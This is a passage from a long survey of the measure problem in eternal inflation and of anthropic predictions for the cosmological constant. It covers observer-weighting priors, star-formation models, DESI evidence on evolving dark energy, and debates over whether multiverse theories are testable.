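*Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010) argues that defining probability with a cutoff implies that time can end. In its thought experiment, every observer looks at a watch at one o'clock and again at two. Wherever we put the cutoff, some observers will have seen one o'clock but not yet two, and in an exponentially growing population their share does not shrink as the cutoff moves later. If probability is defined by counting events inside the cutoff, observing two o'clock is less probable than observing one o'clock. This makes sense only if some observers who see one o'clock never reach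 two, because time ends for them first.

The probability that time will end within a given period depends on the cutoff. With a fixed volume around one path, half of the galaxies now inside will have left once space has doubled in volume, which takes about 3.3 billion years, so there is a 50 percent chance that time will end within that period. With the causal patch, the period is 3.7 billion years. Under that cutoff, nobody could watch time end for someone else, because anyone in a position to see it would already have reached the cutoff.

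Bousso and colleagues support their conclusion with a puzzle that Guth and Vanchurin devised. A fair coin decides whether you sleep for a minute or an hour. Suppose the ensemble grows ninefold in the 59 minutes between the two wake-up times. Before the cutoff, nine people wake from short naps for each one who wakes from a long nap, so when you wake you should be 90 percent sure that you slept for only a minute. Yet you seem to have learned nothing since the toss, when the probability was 50 percent. If you then go back to sleep until just over an hour after the toss, whatever the coin showed, the probability returns to 50 percent. The puzzle disappears if time can end, because some of the people who took the long nap never woke up, so waking up is evidence for the short one.

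Guth and Vanchurin answer that time need not end. However large N is, about half of the whole numbers up to N exceed N when doubled, but every whole number can be doubled. The cutoff is likewise only a step in calculating a limit, and the ensemble continues beyond it. They accept instead that probabilities in eternal inflation favour outcomes that are reported sooner, which they call time-delay bias. This is consistent, but it means your probability for a fair coin can change even though you have learned nothing about it.

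Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of cutoff. In his thought experiment, a machine creates a group of three observers every hour, forever. One has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but nobody has looked. Each group shares an apartment and knows how the machine works, so each member must assign a probability of one third to having the blue card. The machine then moves everyone into new apartments, each shared by one person with a blue card and one with a red card. This is possible because the supply of people with blue cards never runs out. The machine slows time in some of the rooms so that everyone meets their new partner after the same wait.

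The two people in each pair now know that exactly one of them has a blue card. They have the same information, so each should think the probability of having it is one half. But they earlier put that probability at one third, and they have learned nothing since, because they always knew that they would move. So no measure can satisfy both of Olum's requirements, which are that probabilities should stay the same when we learn nothing, and that people with the same information should agree about what they will both see.

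Olum accepts that an end of time would remove the conflict, since a finite universe needs no cutoff. But he sees no reason to introduce a cutoff to handle an infinite universe and then treat the cutoff as a physical boundary. One could as easily conclude that inflation isn't eternal. Some measures meet both requirements in simple versions of eternal inflation by treating each universe separately, but they fail in other ways, such as counting the infinitely many Boltzmann brains in each universe's empty future.

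### The probability that inflation happened

The choice of a time causes a similar dispute about how likely inflation was to occur. Here the ensemble consists of all the histories that Einstein's equations allow for a single, simple universe with an inflaton field. In 1987 Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart showed that the equations provide a natural measure on these histories. But the measure's total is infinite, so it gives no definite probability for inflation. To get a probability, we have to choose a stage of cosmic history, count only universes that are below some size at that stage, and then let the size limit grow.

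Smeenk reports that Carroll and Tam applied a size limit at a time before inflation and estimated that the probability of enough inflation to explain what we see was close to 1. Gibbons and Turok applied the limit after inflation and calculated a probability of about 10^−80. Enough inflation means 60 successive expansions by a factor of e, which together increase a universe's volume by a factor of e^180, or about 10^78. A size limit applied after inflation therefore excludes far more of the histories that inflated than the same limit applied before it, which accounts for most of the gap between the two probabilities. Smeenk does not defend either choice of time. People can use the same equations and the same measure and still disagree about whether inflation was probable or almost impossible.

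### Whether quantum gravity will supply the measure

Freivogel thinks that either the ratio of one kind of observation to another has no meaning in eternal inflation, or a quantum theory of gravity will define it. Black-hole physics gives some reason to hope for a definition, because it suggests that ordinary gravitational theory fails when we combine regions that cannot exchange signals.

String theorists can describe certain spaces with a negative cosmological constant exactly, because a theory with gravity in those spaces is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the boundary. If eternal inflation has a similar description, a limit on how fine a detail the boundary theory can represent would correspond to a latest time in the inflating space, which would serve as a cutoff. But nobody has such a description for eternal inflation, and physicists who have tried to derive a cutoff from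 this idea have arrived at different ones. Freivogel points out that if the boundary theory were of the usual kind, only quantities that did not depend on the limit would have physical meaning. The ratios we want do depend on it, so this approach needs a boundary theory with a built-in limit.

If no such theory appears, the measure remains a choice. Smeenk argues that probabilities from a cutoff are only as well justified as the cutoff, and that eternal inflation lacks the symmetries that might single one out. The measure would then be a law in addition to the ensemble, as Page argued about unlimited ensembles. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang also regard the measure as an integral part of a cosmological theory. Until someone derives it, they would treat each simple candidate as a hypothesis and discard those that conflict with observation. This raises the question of whether the data used to choose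 a measure can also test it.

### Ignorance without probabilities

The philosopher John Norton (2009) argues that probability is the wrong tool here because it can't cleanly separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it. We might give a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 because we have good reason to reject it, or because we know nothing and have divided our belief equally among 1,000 possibilities. An argument about ensembles that starts from ignorance can therefore seem to give strong evidence.

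Norton (2018), in *Eternal Inflation*, compares the ensemble to a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Because the lottery is fair, renumbering the tickets should make no difference. We could renumber them so that the even-numbered tickets become the multiples of three, so these two sets must have the same chance of containing the winner. The same argument applies to any two infinite sets that each leave out infinitely many tickets, so all such sets must have the same probability, p. The even and odd tickets together make up the whole lottery, so p must be one half. But we can also divide the tickets into three such sets, according to their remainder when divided by three, so p must also be one third, which is a contradiction.

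Norton argues that a weaker logic still allows some predictions, but none that would help us decide for or against eternal inflation. Parker (2020), in *Comparative infinite lottery logic*, replies that Norton's negative results depend on a particular way of treating chances, and develops a logic of comparisons instead. Defenders of cutoffs can also question the analogy between universes and lottery numbers, because the numbers are only labels, whereas universes form in space and time. Every cutoff based on time assumes that the order in which universes form is relevant. Norton's conclusion holds for eternal inflation only if no such order is physically significant, and the search for a measure has not yet settled whether one is.

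Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, agrees with much of Norton's account of ignorance but wants to keep a form of Bayesian reasoning. He represents ignorance with a family of probability functions instead of a single one. If one acceptable measure gave our observations a probability of 0.3 and another gave them one in a million, we would keep both values rather than average them. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't make the ensemble easier to test. If acceptable measures gave our observations every probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the observations could not count clearly for or against the theory.

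### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Janssen still described the measure problem as unsolved in 2026. Some recent work tries to avoid the infinity rather than find a new way to count it. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the usual case for eternal inflation confuses quantum uncertainty with real random jumps in the field. Ordinary quantum theory has no such jumps without some kind of measurement, so the usual case seems to fail. Theories of spontaneous collapse add random physical events that do produce jumps, so they could bring eternal inflation back. The paper examines whether inflation in such a theory could avoid becoming eternal and still fit the data. Its argument concerns a field that slides and fluctuates, so bubbles that form by tunnelling would need separate treatment.

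The measure problem can also matter when the constants are the same everywhere. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) studies models in which every region ends up in the same state, and finds two kinds of universe besides the one these models usually describe. Weighting all three by the volume that could support life, it concludes that we should expect to be in one of the new kinds. It says that most approaches to the measure problem lead to similar conclusions, and that anyone who rejects this weighting must also give up a common explanation of how inflation began, in which inflating regions, however rare at first, come to occupy most of the volume.

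Other recent papers treat the problem as a reason to doubt inflation or the multiverse. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists the measure and youngness problems among inflation's open difficulties, and argues that an infinite multiverse makes the theory less predictive. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) compares our universe to a royal flush in poker. Someone will get one if enough hands are dealt, but we can't calculate how rare our universe is, as we can for a royal flush.

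In *The Topological Multiverse as the Self-Consistent Extension of Everettian QM*, Shaya (2025) proposes that the quantum state of the universe includes spaces with many different shapes and numbers of dimensions, each of which develops its own laws. He argues that habitable universes need only occur among them and need not have any particular weight. He can therefore explain, without solving the measure problem, why there is a habitable universe, but predicting what its inhabitants should observe would still require probabilities, which he leaves for future work.

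## The cosmological constant as a test case

Without a solution to the measure problem, cosmologists cannot say how likely most constants are to have the values we measure. The physicist Steven Weinberg published an argument that avoids this difficulty for the cosmological constant Λ in 1987, eleven years before astronomers found that Λ is not zero. Defenders of ensemble theories often cite this case. Later estimates of the probability of a value as small as ours range from 0.5 percent to 93 percent.

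### How small the constant is

When the distances between galaxies double, the density of matter falls to an eighth, but the energy density of empty space stays the same. Like the inflaton's energy, it therefore speeds up the expansion of space. In early 1998 two teams of astronomers announced that distant supernovae (exploding stars) showed this acceleration. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026) gives this "dark energy" as 68 to 70 percent of the universe's total energy. Its density is still very low, equivalent to the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms per cubic metre.

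Quantum theory leads us to expect far more vacuum energy than we observe. Every field has some energy in each of its possible vibrations, even in empty space. If we add up this energy for all vibrations up to some maximum energy E, the density is proportional to E^4. The observed density corresponds to a maximum of about a thousandth of an electronvolt. Physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to take over at the Planck energy, about 10^27 electronvolts. If we use that as the maximum, E is 10^30 times as large and the density is 10^120 times as large.

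The gap is smaller if the sum stops at a lower energy. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, consider a maximum of 10 trillion electronvolts, which leaves a gap of about 64 orders of magnitude. They also point out that the simple sum conflicts with relativity. A better calculation gives a density that depends on the masses of the known particles, and the heaviest of these, the top quark, still contributes about 10^57 times too much.

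The total could be small anyway, because some contributions are positive and others negative, and Einstein's equations allow an additional constant. But the contributions would have to cancel almost perfectly, and nobody knows why they should. Before 1998, many physicists expected to discover a principle that made the total exactly zero.

### Weinberg's bound

Galaxies form because gravity pulls matter together. A region slightly denser than its surroundings expands more slowly, eventually stops expanding, and collapses. If the energy of empty space comes to dominate before the region stops expanding, the region never collapses. Raising Λ eightfold makes this energy dominate when the distances between galaxies are half as large, which leaves less time for structures to form. Clumps that have already collapsed survive but stop merging into larger ones.

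Weinberg assumed that the earliest galaxies condensed when distances in the universe were about 5.5 times smaller than they are now. Matter was then 5.5³, or about 166, times as dense. A simple model of collapse adds a factor of about 3.3, so the energy density of empty space could be up to about 550 times the present density of matter without preventing these galaxies from forming. Without galaxies there would be no stars, no heavy elements and, presumably, no observers. A separate bound applies to negative values, because they make a universe collapse, and it must last long enough for observers to appear.

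Weinberg noted that the bound was quite large, and wrote that if observations showed Λ to be far below it, anthropic reasoning would not explain why Λ is so small. Astronomers later found a value about 2.2 times the density of matter, roughly 1/250 of the bound.

### Why the prior should be flat

To predict where Λ is likely to lie below an upper bound, we need the weights that the ensemble gives to different values of Λ, usually called the prior. Weinberg argued that we can take the prior to be flat, so that equal intervals of Λ have equal weight, even though we know almost nothing about the ensemble. No known mechanism singles out zero. If Λ is a sum of huge positive and negative terms, the total is near zero only when the terms happen to nearly cancel, and a total slightly above zero is about as likely as one slightly below it.

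The range of Λ that permits galaxies is also extremely narrow compared with the range Λ might cover. Observers need Λ to be below perhaps a few thousand times its observed value, while the possible values extend to about 10^120 times that value. A smooth weighting over the full range is practically constant across such a narrow part of it, so we need only the observer count.

The argument also requires the ensemble to contain values of the constant that are close enough together. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000* (Dimopoulos, 2026), a memoir of particle physics, describes how Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski showed that string theory could supply them. In their model, a large negative constant combines with many independent positive contributions, each of which comes in fixed steps. With enough contributions, the possible totals lie very close together near zero. If 10^500 states were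 spread evenly over a range of 10^120 units, there would be 10^380 in each unit.

Shortly before the 1998 discovery, Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg went beyond the bound and calculated how likely observers are to measure a Λ as small as ours. They assumed a flat prior and took the number of observers to be proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. This fraction falls gradually as Λ rises, starting well below the value at which no galaxy can form. They found a probability of roughly 5 to 12 percent, depending on their other assumptions. If observers were equally common at every value up to Weinberg's bound, the probability would be 0.4 percent.

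### How the prior changes the answer

If observers are equally common in every universe where Λ is at most 100 times our value, and absent where Λ is larger, then with a flat prior the probability that an observer measures our value or less is 1 percent.

Now suppose that the prior is flat in the logarithm, so that every factor of ten has equal weight, and that it extends from one thousandth of our value to 100 times it. Three of the five factors of ten in this range lie below our value, so the probability of a value at or below ours rises to 60 percent, although the observers and the physics are the same as before.

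Weinberg rejects the logarithmic prior because it treats zero as a special point. The prior gives as much weight to the interval between a thousandth and a hundredth as to that between 10 and 100, which is 10,000 times as wide, so the weight per unit increases towards zero. We would need a physical reason for this, and the sum of large, unrelated terms does not provide one. The logarithmic prior also excludes zero and negative values, and its lower limit is arbitrary. If we extend it down to a millionth of our value, the probability rises from 60 to 75 percent.

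Another prior, between these two, is flat in E rather than Λ. A possible reason to choose it is that the energy density goes as E^4. In the simple example, the probability of a value no larger than ours is then the fourth root of 1/100, or about 32 percent. Sorini and colleagues considered this prior and found no compelling argument for it. It also requires Λ to be positive, although negative values arise naturally in the string landscape.

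### Star formation in universes with different constants

In the most thorough recent version of the calculation, Sorini and colleagues counted stars in model universes that begin as copies of ours and differ only in Λ, which ranges from zero to 100,000 times the observed value. They varied only Λ because they had Weinberg's argument for its prior and no comparable argument for any other constant.

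Their model adds up star formation in haloes, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. A standard formula gives the number of haloes of each mass at each time. In the early universe, when gas is dense and cools quickly, the rate of star formation depends on how long cold gas takes to turn into stars. Later it depends on how quickly the remaining gas cools. Winds from supernovae blow gas out of the smaller haloes. The model reproduces the observed history of star formation in our universe to within a factor of about two. Unlike a computer simulation, it can follow each universe indefinitely far into the future.

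The fraction of ordinary matter that ever becomes stars peaks at about 27 percent, when Λ is around a tenth of its value in our universe. The fraction is 23 percent in ours and about a third of the peak when Λ is zero. In a universe with a very small Λ, haloes keep merging and become more diffuse, so their gas cools slowly. A large Λ stops the merging early, leaving small, dense haloes that form stars efficiently. When Λ is 10,000 times our value, stars form only in haloes of about 10^8 to 10^9 solar masses, at most about a thousandth of the mass of the Milky Way's halo.

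Our universe is therefore nearly as good as any at making stars, which seems to favour the anthropic explanation, but star formation declines slowly as Λ increases. Its efficiency falls below 5 percent only when Λ is more than 100 times our value, and below a tenth of its peak only beyond about 500 times. Under a flat prior, values of Λ between 50 and 100 times ours have 50 times the weight of values between zero and ours. Stars form at least a fifth as efficiently in the higher range, so at least nine times as many form there as in the lower range.

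Sorini and colleagues assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the fraction of matter that becomes stars, and found that the median cosmological constant observers should measure is 539 times ours. About two thirds of observers should find a value between 73 and 2,306 times ours, and only 0.5 percent should find our value or less. Our value therefore has a typicality of about 0.01 on Page's score, which is roughly his threshold for ruling out a theory.

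They suggest that either the anthropic approach is invalid or more constants than Λ must vary across the ensemble. They also acknowledge that some of their assumptions could be wrong. The model does not separately include the energy that giant black holes release into their galaxies, which might suppress star formation in the far future, when most stars form in universes with a large Λ. Including this energy could raise the 0.5 percent. On the other hand, some astronomers have estimated that star formation may end after about 10^13 years. This would remove more stars from universes with a small Λ and make our value even less probable.

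The model also bears on a second coincidence, which cosmologists call the "why now" problem. Matter and dark energy have similar densities at present, although matter was far denser in the past and will be far more dilute in the future. Dicke solved Dirac's puzzle by noting that observers live when stars are shining. The same argument explains this coincidence in our universe, but only because Λ is so small, which itself needs an explanation. The Sun formed close to the time when the two densities were equal, after about 25 percent of all the stars that will ever exist had formed. If Λ were 100 times larger, half of all stars would have formed by an age of about 20 billion years, when dark energy would already be about 10^14 times as dense as matter.

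### Earlier simulations

Other groups have run detailed simulations of galaxy formation with different values of Λ. In 2018, Luke Barnes and colleagues simulated values up to 300 times ours and followed each universe for about 20 billion years. Their results changed little under three different assumptions about observers: that they appear five billion years after their star forms, that they tend to appear late in a star's life, and that they are also more common around stars rich in heavy elements.

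The probability of our value of Λ or less depended strongly on the choice of measure. It was 1.9 to 2.5 percent when every piece of matter was equally likely to be in a universe with any value of Λ, but 73 to 93 percent when Barnes and colleagues counted only observers inside a causal patch or a causal diamond. These two measures count fewer galaxies in universes with a larger Λ, because a larger Λ shrinks the region that one observer could interact with. Sorini and colleagues, who give all the figures in the table below, find the motivation for these measures obscure. Galaxies on opposite sides of our sky can be unable to interact with each other, yet both may contain observers.

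| Calculation | What it counts | Median, as a multiple of our value | Probability of our value or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoh and colleagues (2017) | Stars formed by 15 billion years | 9.1 to 12 | 6.7 to 9.7% |
| Barnes and colleagues (2018) | Observers per unit of mass | 45 to 59 | 1.9 to 2.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues (2018) | Observers in a causal diamond | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73 to 90% |
| Barnes and colleagues (2018) | Observers in a causal patch | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86 to 93% |
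| Oh and colleagues (2022) | All stars | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues (2024) | All stars | 539 | 0.5% |

All of these calculations use a flat prior. Apart from the two causal measures, they all put our value in the lower tail of the distribution, but they disagree about how far down it is. Differences in the length of time they cover explain little of this disagreement. When Sorini and colleagues stopped their calculation at the time the 2018 simulations ended, their figure rose only from 0.5 percent to 0.7 percent.

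The range of Λ may explain more of the disagreement. In the 2024 model, over half of all observers measure a value above the highest that Barnes and colleagues simulated, which was 300 times ours. If we exclude those observers, the probability of measuring our value or less is between 1 and 3 percent, which is consistent with the 2018 figures. Most of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how efficiently stars form in universes very unlike ours, where astronomers have no observations to check the models against.

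### Weighting by possible observations

Glenn Starkman and Roberto Trotta argued in 2006 that the number of observers is only one possible way to weight universes. We could just as well weight each universe by the total number of observations that anyone in it could ever make. Every observation uses energy, and a larger Λ reduces the energy that observers can collect because it carries distant matter out of their reach. It also raises the lowest temperature at which their instruments can work, so each observation needs more energy. Universes with a small Λ therefore have by far the greatest weight.

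A made-up example shows how much the choice of weighting matters. Suppose the number of possible observations is inversely proportional to the square of Λ, for values between a thousandth of ours and 100 times ours. With a flat prior, weighting universes by this number gives a probability of about 0.1 percent for a value at least as large as ours, so our Λ is surprisingly large. Weighting all universes equally gives about 99 percent, so our Λ is surprisingly small. Starkman and Trotta likewise found an extremely small probability for a value as large as ours. They concluded that anthropic reasoning cannot explain Λ unless a fundamental principle determines which weighting to use.

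Weighting by observations has an odd consequence, since a civilization that makes a trillion observations would count a trillion times as much as one that makes a single observation. But measuring Λ is itself an observation, and a long-lived civilization might measure it repeatedly. Anyone who rejects this weighting must apply the typicality assumption to observers rather than observations, which is a choice of reference class.

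### Letting other constants vary

Sorini and colleagues suggest that an ensemble in which more constants vary might fit our universe better. But a universe with more matter or stronger gravity, for example, could form galaxies despite a larger Λ, so including such universes moves the predicted Λ further from our value.

The unevenness of the early universe has an especially strong effect. If the initial differences in density were ten times as large, galaxies would form when the universe was about a tenth the size, and matter a thousand times denser, than when ours formed. The highest value of Λ that permits galaxies would then be a thousand times higher. If half the ensemble were like this, with observers equally common at all values up to 100,000 times our Λ, and the other half kept the limit of 100 times, the probability of measuring our value or less under a flat prior would fall from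 1 percent to about 0.002 percent.

The 2024 result could also be read the other way. Galaxies that formed so early would be very dense, and stars passing close to one another might pull planets out of their orbits. If few observers could live in such galaxies, most of the extra weight would disappear. But physicists would then have to estimate how habitable each kind of universe is and find a prior for every constant that varies. Weinberg's argument does not supply these priors, since there is no reason to expect the weights to be level over the range of initial unevenness that permits life. This reading could therefore save the ensemble explanation only by giving up the feature that made Λ a good test, which was that its prior could be treated as level.

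### Whether dark energy is changing

The calculations so far assume that dark energy is constant. Physicists test this with a quantity called w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density never changes. If w is above −1 the density falls as space expands, and if it is below −1 the density rises. Most analyses let w change steadily with the size of the universe, a (which is 1 today):

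w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures the positions and distances of millions of galaxies, has supplied much of the evidence that dark energy changes over time. Sound waves in the hot early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely than chance to be a particular distance apart. That distance grows as space expands and is now about 480 million light years. Astronomers can use it as a ruler to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

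DESI's measurements alone are not strong evidence that dark energy changes over time, but combining them with other data gives stronger evidence. Combined with measurements of the microwave background, the survey's first results, published in 2024, departed from a constant by 2.6σ, and its second, published in 2025, by 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a departure of at least 3σ about three times in a thousand. Physicists usually require 5σ, or less than one in a million, for a discovery. Anchordoqui and Lüst say there are hints in the data that the density of dark energy has fallen by about 10 percent over the last several billion years.

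When supernovae were added to the second set of DESI results, the departure from a cosmological constant was 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue. After astronomers corrected the supernova calibration and the estimated masses of the host galaxies, all three catalogues gave between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. This closer agreement makes an error in any one catalogue a less likely explanation.

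Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined two of the catalogues into the largest sample so far, with 2,884 likely supernovae. Together with the other data, it gives w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, a 3.3σ departure from a constant. But their Bayesian comparison only weakly favoured changing dark energy over a constant. A theory with two more adjustable numbers fits better at its best values, but its prior probability is spread over all the values those numbers might have had. How much this counts against it depends on how wide a range we allow, and *Cosmological inference from a joint DESI DR1 full-shape power spectrum and bispectrum* (2026) also finds that its limits on changing dark energy are sensitive to that choice.

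The Dark Energy Survey, which mapped galaxies and supernovae with a different telescope, provides a partly independent check. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found a 2.2σ departure from constant dark energy using that survey alone, and 3.0σ after adding DESI and the microwave background. Leaving out any one kind of data gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the microwave background and DESI disagree by between 2σ and 3.7σ if dark energy is constant, and that allowing it to change over time reduces the disagreement.

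Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* reported in November 2026 that the Dark Energy Survey's final results did not quite fit the leading theory. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling, *Dark energy could be fading*, 2026). Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse. The evidence is suggestive, but it has stayed near 3σ as the data have improved.

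### What a changing dark energy would do to the argument

A change of this size would hardly affect galaxy formation. If the best-fitting values of Camilleri and colleagues are right, dark energy has never been more than about 5 percent denser than it is today, and it was less dense when the first galaxies formed. Weinberg's observation that too much dark energy prevents galaxies from forming would still hold. The predicted number of stars might change more, because the 2024 model predicts that about two thirds of our universe's stars will form in the future, and we don't know how dark energy will behave then.

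The case for a flat prior would weaken more. Abbott and colleagues note that if some principle makes the energy of empty space zero, or far smaller than the present density of dark energy, then dark energy could plausibly come from a field that has not yet reached its lowest energy. Weinberg's argument assumes there is no such principle. If there is one, zero is a special value, and we do not need observer selection to explain why Λ is small.

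The principle need not make the constant exactly zero. Suppose the field eventually settles at a hundredth of today's density. In the simple example with a limit of 100, the probability of a constant that small or smaller under the flat prior is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, and it would be lower still if less energy remained.

Sorini and colleagues observe that theories with such a field generally move the fine-tuning to another parameter, such as the field's mass scale. That parameter might vary across an ensemble, so an anthropic explanation could apply to it instead of to the constant. But Weinberg's reason for a flat prior depended on Λ being a sum of large, unrelated terms, so physicists would need a new argument for how to weight the parameter's values before they could predict anything.

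Some string theorists would welcome the change, because they have long tried to construct a stable universe with a positive Λ and found it very difficult. Anchordoqui and Lüst take this as a sign that a constant dark energy may be inconsistent with quantum gravity. If that is right, the string landscape does not contain the stable universes with different positive constants that the usual version of the anthropic argument requires. The reasoning about observers would still hold, but it could no longer use its best-known ensemble.

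### Success or failure

Dimopoulos first heard the argument from Weinberg on 19 October 1987 and left thinking that "the great man had lost his marbles". He now regards the outcome as "a striking success of anthropic reasoning". The value found in 1998 was well below Weinberg's bound, but the calculation by Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg gave values in that range an appreciable probability. He adds that this did not prove that other universes exist, and that the inference depends on which constants vary and how we weight the universes.

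The 2024 result casts doubt on that second condition but does not settle whether it holds. The success Dimopoulos describes rests on a probability of 5 to 12 percent from a simple account of how matter collects into galaxies. The 2022 simulations give a similar figure, but the 2024 model gives a tenth of it or less. If the 2024 figure is right, the prediction was correct that Λ would be tiny by the standards of particle physics and need not be zero, but its estimate of Λ's likely size was wrong by a factor of several hundred.

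How much a factor of several hundred matters depends on the rival theory. If there is only one universe, and its Λ was equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 10^120 units, the probability of a value as small as ours is about 10^−120, and the ensemble's 0.5 percent is far higher. But if we count only values of Λ that allow life under both theories, the single-universe theory also gives a probability of 0.5 percent, and the observed value favours neither.

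A theory that derived Λ from known quantities would be a more serious rival. If it predicted the observed value correctly, the evidence would favour it over the ensemble by about 8 to 1 on the 2022 figure and about 200 to 1 on the 2024 figure. Dimopoulos says that no explanation of this kind is generally accepted. One candidate is a model by Lombriser, a co-author of the 2024 paper, which predicts that dark energy makes up 70.4 percent of the universe, given the typical size of collapsed structures.

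## Which tests an ensemble theory can fail

Smeenk points out that in 1987 Weinberg listed four proposals that could each supply universes with different values of the cosmological constant, Λ, and that Weinberg's argument about Λ works with any of them. A value far outside the expected range would therefore have counted against all four, and a value inside it does not favour one over the others.

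The argument tests the general idea that constants vary from universe to universe and observers see only the values that allow observers to exist. It hardly tests any particular theory of what produces the universes and how often each value occurs. A particular theory can fail while the general idea survives, as when cosmologists abandoned the proper-time cutoff but kept eternal inflation.

### Why different ensembles predict the same thing

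Smeenk argues that predictions about typical observers would rarely distinguish between ensemble theories, even if we had no doubts about typicality or the meaning of the probabilities. The low-energy constants may vary randomly whichever theory is true, physicists can choose the measure to suit the data, and nobody knows which universes are habitable.

Eternal inflation creates universes through processes at enormous energies, but the constants that govern stars and chemistry belong to physics at energies many orders of magnitude lower. In the quantum theories physicists use, low-energy behavior depends very little on high-energy details. For this reason Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, objects to claims that eternal inflation can be tested through these constants. He argues that they should come out essentially at random, so the ensemble would look just like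 one that contained every combination of constants. To test the mechanism, a physicist would have to show how it affects the low-energy constants, and Smeenk finds many discussions vague on this point. Stoeger and colleagues had earlier complained that nobody had developed any of the proposals far enough to describe its ensemble in detail.

If a theory does not specify its own measure, a prediction tests only the theory and the measure together. Suppose a false theory allows ten reasonable measures, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing with the data by luck. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one measure agrees is about 65 percent, so a physicist who can choose the measure after seeing the data can probably make the theory fit. When two theories each allow a collection of measures, any difference between their predictions is likely to disappear.

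A comparison between theories can reverse if we are wrong about which universes are habitable. Suppose that 20 of 100 habitable universes in theory A have our value of a constant, but only 10 of 100 in theory B do. Our value then favours A by two to one. If someone discovers that life is also possible in 300 more of theory A's universes, none of which has our value, A's share falls to 5 percent and the evidence favours B by two to one. Such a discovery could easily happen. Smeenk cites a calculation in which the number of Sun-like stars rich in heavy elements has several peaks as the cosmological parameters vary, some far from our own values.

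Considering only habitable universes can also hide real differences between ensembles. Smeenk compares eternal inflation with an ordinary Big Bang without inflation, in an infinite space where conditions vary at random from place to place. Regions as smooth as ours would be extremely rare in that space, and their rarity used to be an argument for inflation. But if observers need conditions like ours, most observers would live in such regions, and the theory without inflation would pass the same test as eternal inflation.

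Physicists often value predictions that stay the same under different measures and different assumptions about observers. Such predictions are more reliable, but their success reveals little about the process that made the ensemble. Smeenk concludes that these predictions only test whether an ensemble is compatible with what we observe.

### Unobservable universes and computable predictions

These reasons are separate from the common objection that we can't see the other universes. Page's answer to that objection is that science doesn't require every entity in a theory to be observable. It looks for the simplest theory that explains and predicts what we do observe, and that theory may refer to things nobody can see. An ensemble theory would still need a measure, but if it were simpler than the best single-universe theory and predicted our observations better, its success would be a reason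 to believe in the unobserved universes too.

Tegmark and colleagues, like Aguirre, think that having only one universe to observe is not a fatal problem, because a single very improbable result can count against a theory. They think ensemble theories are hard to test because physicists generally can't calculate the distribution of values these theories predict.

That does not answer Smeenk's objection that even a successful calculation may not distinguish one theory from another, but it does show that we should look for better tests in theories that make some further claim about our own universe. In axion theories where the density of dark matter varies from region to region, for example, the axion field already existed during inflation, and quantum fluctuations would have made it slightly uneven. A higher energy of inflation would have made the field more uneven, and too much unevenness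 would show in the microwave background. Tegmark and colleagues calculate that the energy of inflation must therefore have been below about 10^13 GeV, whereas inflation would have produced detectable gravitational waves only at about 10^16 GeV or more. Detecting such waves would rule out the simplest theories of this kind, whatever we assumed about observers.

An ensemble theory could also gain support from a well-tested theory that implies it, as inflation seems to imply eternal inflation. Smeenk considers this defence promising but sees a danger in it. Inflation needs a suitable starting state, and some physicists explain that state by saying that observers could live only in regions where inflation began. But the same reasoning could explain the smoothness of our universe directly, without inflation. The argument for inflation as the origin of cosmic structure may be safer, because different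 models of inflation predict different patterns of unevenness and observations can rule some of them out. However, this supports the ensemble only if inflation is eternal, and the usual calculations ignore how the inflation field's random jumps would alter the spacetime around them.

Finally, physicists may turn to an ensemble because they think every other explanation has failed. This argument would also fail if someone derived the constant from a law. Smeenk notes that the argument is only as good as its list of alternatives, because if the true theory isn't on the list, eliminating the others leaves a false one.

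### Smolin's condition

Smolin follows the philosopher Karl Popper in requiring that a scientific theory be falsifiable, meaning that someone must be able to do an experiment whose result could show that at least one of the theory's premises is false. He insists on this because experts who disagree about a theory can settle the matter by evidence only if some evidence could count against it. Otherwise they may disagree indefinitely.

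He applies the requirement to ensembles in which the constants vary at random and universes like ours are rare. No discovery about our universe can contradict such a theory, because the ensemble will contain at least one universe where the discovery holds. An improbable discovery doesn't count against it either, since the theory already allows our universe to be improbable.

That last step does not follow if we also assume typicality, because a universe that is rare in the whole ensemble can still be common among those with observers. Smolin rejects this reply, arguing that a reasonable change in the ensemble we are assumed to be typical of can make the same reasoning lead to a false conclusion instead of a true one. His case against random ensembles is therefore no stronger than his case against typicality. He also denies that Weinberg's bound was a successful prediction from an ensemble.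 Our universe contains galaxies, so Λ can't be large enough to prevent them, whether or not other universes exist and whether or not life needs galaxies.

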